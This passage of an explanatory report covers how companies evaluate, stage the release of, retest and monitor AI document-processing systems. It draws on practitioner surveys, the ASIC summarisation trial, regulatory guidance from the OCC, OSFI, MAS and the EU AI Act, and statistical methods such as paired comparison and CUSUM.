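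Companies can now choose from several ready-made testing packages. *AgentAssay* (2026) describes DeepEval, which scores faithfulness, relevance and hallucination, and promptfoo, which checks outputs against conditions that the developer writes. It criticizes such tools for measuring quality at one moment without formally testing whether a new version is worse. This criticism favors the competing tool that the paper introduces. Another package, agentrial, already addresses part of this problem by running an agent several times, calculating Wilson intervals and testing for differences between versions.

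Such packages save programming time, but the company still has to supply representative documents and gold answers, which are the most expensive part.

### What companies actually do

Few companies seem to test this thoroughly. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on agents that organizations were already using or piloting. In 15 of its 20 case studies, the team had no set of tasks with expected answers and relied instead on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions. In a separate survey, 74 percent of respondents used human checks, 52 percent used model judges and 42 percent used rules. Only 31 people answered that question, so the 74 percent has a Wilson interval of 57 to 86 percent.

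Some obstacles to testing are practical. One team, whose agent helped clinicians obtain insurance approval, learned of mistakes only through lost money or delayed approvals. Teams in regulated fields spent months collecting and labeling data. Four of the five teams that built a test set saved some of this work by starting from existing material, such as logs and support tickets. Teams commonly began with questions that had known answers, then added real users' questions after experts had reviewed them.

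Young companies may do even less. A survey in *AlphaEval* (2026) of 27 AI companies linked to a startup accelerator found that only three had structured test sets with automated scoring, and seven had no explicit criteria. At 19 companies, developers did the testing as a side task. Sixteen reported unstable or inconsistent output, which repeat runs measure. Large banks probably test more, so these figures don't describe business as a whole.

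Twelve of the people van der Maden and colleagues interviewed began with "vibe checks", in which they tried the system informally and judged whether the output felt right. The researchers argue that such checks are a necessary adaptation to language models and that companies should make them more systematic rather than replace them. This is reasonable for creative writing, where people disagree about what is good, but less convincing for invoices, where the total is either right or wrong and can be checked.

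#### A small trial and a costly mistake

Even a small test can prevent a bad decision. In early 2024, the Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC), the country's corporate regulator, tested the language model Llama2-70B against its own staff at summarizing five submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. Reviewers scored the summaries without knowing that a model had written some of them. The staff's summaries scored 81 percent and the model's 47 percent. The model missed nuance and often failed to give the page references ASIC had asked for, and reviewers thought its summaries could create extra work. Five documents are too few to estimate an error rate, and the model is now out of date, but the gap was large enough to show that this system wasn't ready.

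In October 2025, Deloitte's Australian firm agreed to refund part of its fee of about A$440,000 for a report to the Australian government on the rules for penalizing welfare recipients. The report cited academic works that don't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. A university researcher noticed the problems after publication. Deloitte disclosed in a corrected version that it had used GPT-4o, but did not say whether the model had caused the errors. Deloitte would have found the nonexistent works before the government received the report if it had looked up every reference.

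### Public benchmarks and a company's own test

None of the practitioners in van der Maden and colleagues' study used large standard benchmark suites to test their products, and one called such suites "bordering on useless". Several used leaderboards to decide which models to try first.

Public benchmark scores are useful for shortlisting systems, but they are not strong enough evidence to approve one. A large benchmark can reveal small differences and rare errors that a company's own test of 300 documents can't, and its results are free to read. But the benchmark's documents, fields and scoring rules differ from the company's, its makers may sell one of the products tested, and the models may have been trained on its documents.

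NIST introduced a draft guide in January 2026 with *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. It accepts that automated benchmarks can't meet every testing need, and recommends them particularly for organizations short of time, expertise or money. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST has also started a program that tests models on unseen data, beginning with large vision-language models. Using unseen data should make memorization less of a problem, but it won't make the test documents resemble a particular company's invoices.

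A company's own test can also mislead, especially when it compares several products. Suppose five systems all have a true error rate of 2 percent and make independent errors. On 300 documents, each makes six errors on average, but the luckiest of the five will typically make only about three. The company would choose that system and believe its error rate was about 1 percent. Testing the winner again on new documents gives a fairer estimate.

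### What official bodies ask for

In April 2026, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, and two other agencies replaced guidance on models from 2011. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. It also says that banks won't face criticism for not following it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) confirms that the new text replaces the 2011 letter SR 11-7, so a vendor that advertises compliance with SR 11-7 is citing a withdrawn document.

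In November 2026, the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) announced a separate framework for bank examiners. "Super intelligence" is the US government's new term for artificial intelligence, so it can cover an ordinary invoice reader. The framework suggests stricter controls where a failure would do more harm, however sophisticated the software is (OCC, 2026). For example, a simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal text.

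According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), banks may reassess a system after any material change, and monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. A test of 300 documents does little to detect such rare events. The firm stresses that the framework sets no new requirements for banks.

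The updated guideline on models from Canada's financial regulator, OSFI, takes effect on May 1, 2027, and will apply to all federally regulated financial institutions, according to Mondaq's *OSFI quarterly release updates for capital adequacy model risk management*. According to the letter accompanying OSFI's *Guideline E-23*, institutions should ensure that third-party models, like their own, are validated and monitored in proportion to their risk. A bank therefore can't rely only on the accuracy figures an extraction vendor publishes. *OSFI updates and expands scope of Guideline E-23* (2025), by the law firm Torys, warns that many AI vendors may not yet be able to provide the validation and reporting that banks will need.

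The Monetary Authority of Singapore issued final guidelines in October 2026 for all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including generative AI. Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* gives October 7, 2027 as the date the requirements on oversight and risk management take effect. The 2025 proposal covered testing, human oversight and AI from outside vendors, according to Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026).

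The EU AI Act reserves its strictest testing rules for high-risk uses, such as judging whether a person is creditworthy. Providers must test high-risk systems against measures and thresholds they set in advance. Most invoice processing falls outside these rules. Even in a sensitive area, the act exempts some narrow procedural tasks, and its introductory text gives turning unstructured data into structured data as an example. The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people, so it may not apply when a bank extracts income from payslips to score loan applicants.

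### Running beside staff

Tests use past documents, but live work brings new suppliers, missing attachments and unexpected questions. A company can prepare for this by running the system alongside its staff for a few weeks. Both process the same documents, but the company uses only the staff's results, and the staff don't see the system's output. Someone then checks every difference between the two sets of results against the original document.

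This also gives the company a human error rate to compare with. Only 39 percent of the relevant respondents in the survey by Pan and colleagues had compared their agent with existing software or with people doing the work. Here is how such a comparison might turn out for 1,000 invoices:

| | Staff right | Staff wrong |
|---|---|---|
| System right | 960 | 20 |
| System wrong | 12 | 8 |

The system made 20 errors and the staff made 28, but the eight invoices that both got wrong don't show which was more accurate. Of the 32 invoices that only one of them got wrong, the system got 12 wrong and the staff 20. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in five. The company has good reason to think that the system isn't much worse than its staff, but not that it is better.

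If the staff and the system gave the same wrong answer in all eight shared errors, comparing their outputs would not reveal any of them. A checker would have to review invoices on which the two agreed, and a random sample of 100 of those would have about a 58 percent chance of including at least one of the eight errors.

### Releasing in stages

*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (2026) argues that test scores are necessary but not enough to show that an agent is ready for release. A company also needs evidence that it can monitor and audit the agent within a defined range of tasks. Releasing the agent in stages lets the company gather some of this evidence while the consequences of mistakes are still small.

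Many of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed released their agents to employees first, because errors mattered less there and experts were close by. Some let an agent read data but not change anything. A document pipeline could start by suggesting values that a clerk must approve, and then fill in records automatically for one type of invoice that it handles reliably. The company can add other types as each passes its own test, with scans tested separately because success with digital invoices shouldn't count as evidence for them.

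It helps to write down in advance what would stop the release. In van der Maden and colleagues' interviews, one data scientist said that when problems come to light late in development, the team releases the product anyway and promises to deal with them later. Known faults then remain because nobody wants to pay to fix them.

### Retesting after changes

A new model, parser, prompt or schema can introduce errors, even if it is better on average. Pan and colleagues found that newer models sometimes broke existing workflows, so some teams kept an old model running alongside its replacement. If a company changes its embedding model, it has to re-embed all its stored chunks, because vectors from different models aren't comparable.

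The most efficient way to retest a system is to run the old and new versions on the same documents. Suppose the old version makes errors on 6 of 300 documents and the new one on 15. If each version had been tested on different documents, Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing two rates, would give about a 7 percent probability of a difference this large by chance. With the same documents, the company can see which results changed. If the new version failed on 11 documents that the old one had handled correctly and corrected 2 that it had not, the probability of a split this uneven by chance is only about 2 percent. The company can also read those 13 documents to find out what went wrong.

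A provider may change which model a company gets when it asks for "the latest model", without notice, so the company should request a fixed version where the provider offers one. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes Zara, an AI agent that conducts job interviews. Zara's production models ran under fixed version names, so three public launches by the provider between April and July 2026 did not change the interviews. The researchers also reconstructed a dated log of the changes that the agent's developers had made.

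The three launches could then serve as a control. If measured quality had shifted on those dates, the new models couldn't have been the cause, and the researchers would have had to look for another, such as a change in the candidates or the grading. A company with a similar log for its document pipeline could make the same comparison. Providers eventually retire old versions, so using a fixed version only postpones the retest.

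### Monitoring live work

Documents also change over time, so a company should keep sampling finished records, including those that passed automatically. In two of Pan and colleagues' cases, a model judge scored every output and sent doubtful ones to experts, who also checked a random sample of the confident ones. User complaints are a poor substitute for this sampling. A researcher in van der Maden and colleagues' study who worked on legal documents explained that a thumbs-down doesn't show which of many possible errors occurred.

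Weekly samples are often too small to reveal a gradual decline, but a running total can help. One method, called CUSUM, adds up how far each week's errors exceed an allowance and never lets the total fall below zero:

new total = max(0, old total + this week's errors − allowance)

Suppose a company checks 100 records a week and normally finds two errors. Each week it subtracts an allowance of three from the number of errors and adds the result to a running total, which cannot fall below zero. It investigates when the total passes five. Over four weeks it finds 2, 5, 4 and 6 errors, so the total goes from 0 to 2, 3 and 6, and the fourth week triggers an investigation. The second or third week's errors alone could have been due to chance.

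Software can also detect warning signs without gold answers, such as a sudden rise in blank fields, a fall in the number of rows per document or a supplier whose invoices keep failing the sum check. These signs can't measure accuracy, but they appear immediately and cover every document.

According to Torys, OSFI expects institutions to have written monitoring standards that set such limits and the procedures for when a system breaches them, including contingency plans and whom to inform. For a document pipeline, the contingency plan might be to return to the previous version or to send the affected documents to staff, which works only if the company still has enough people who know how to do the job.
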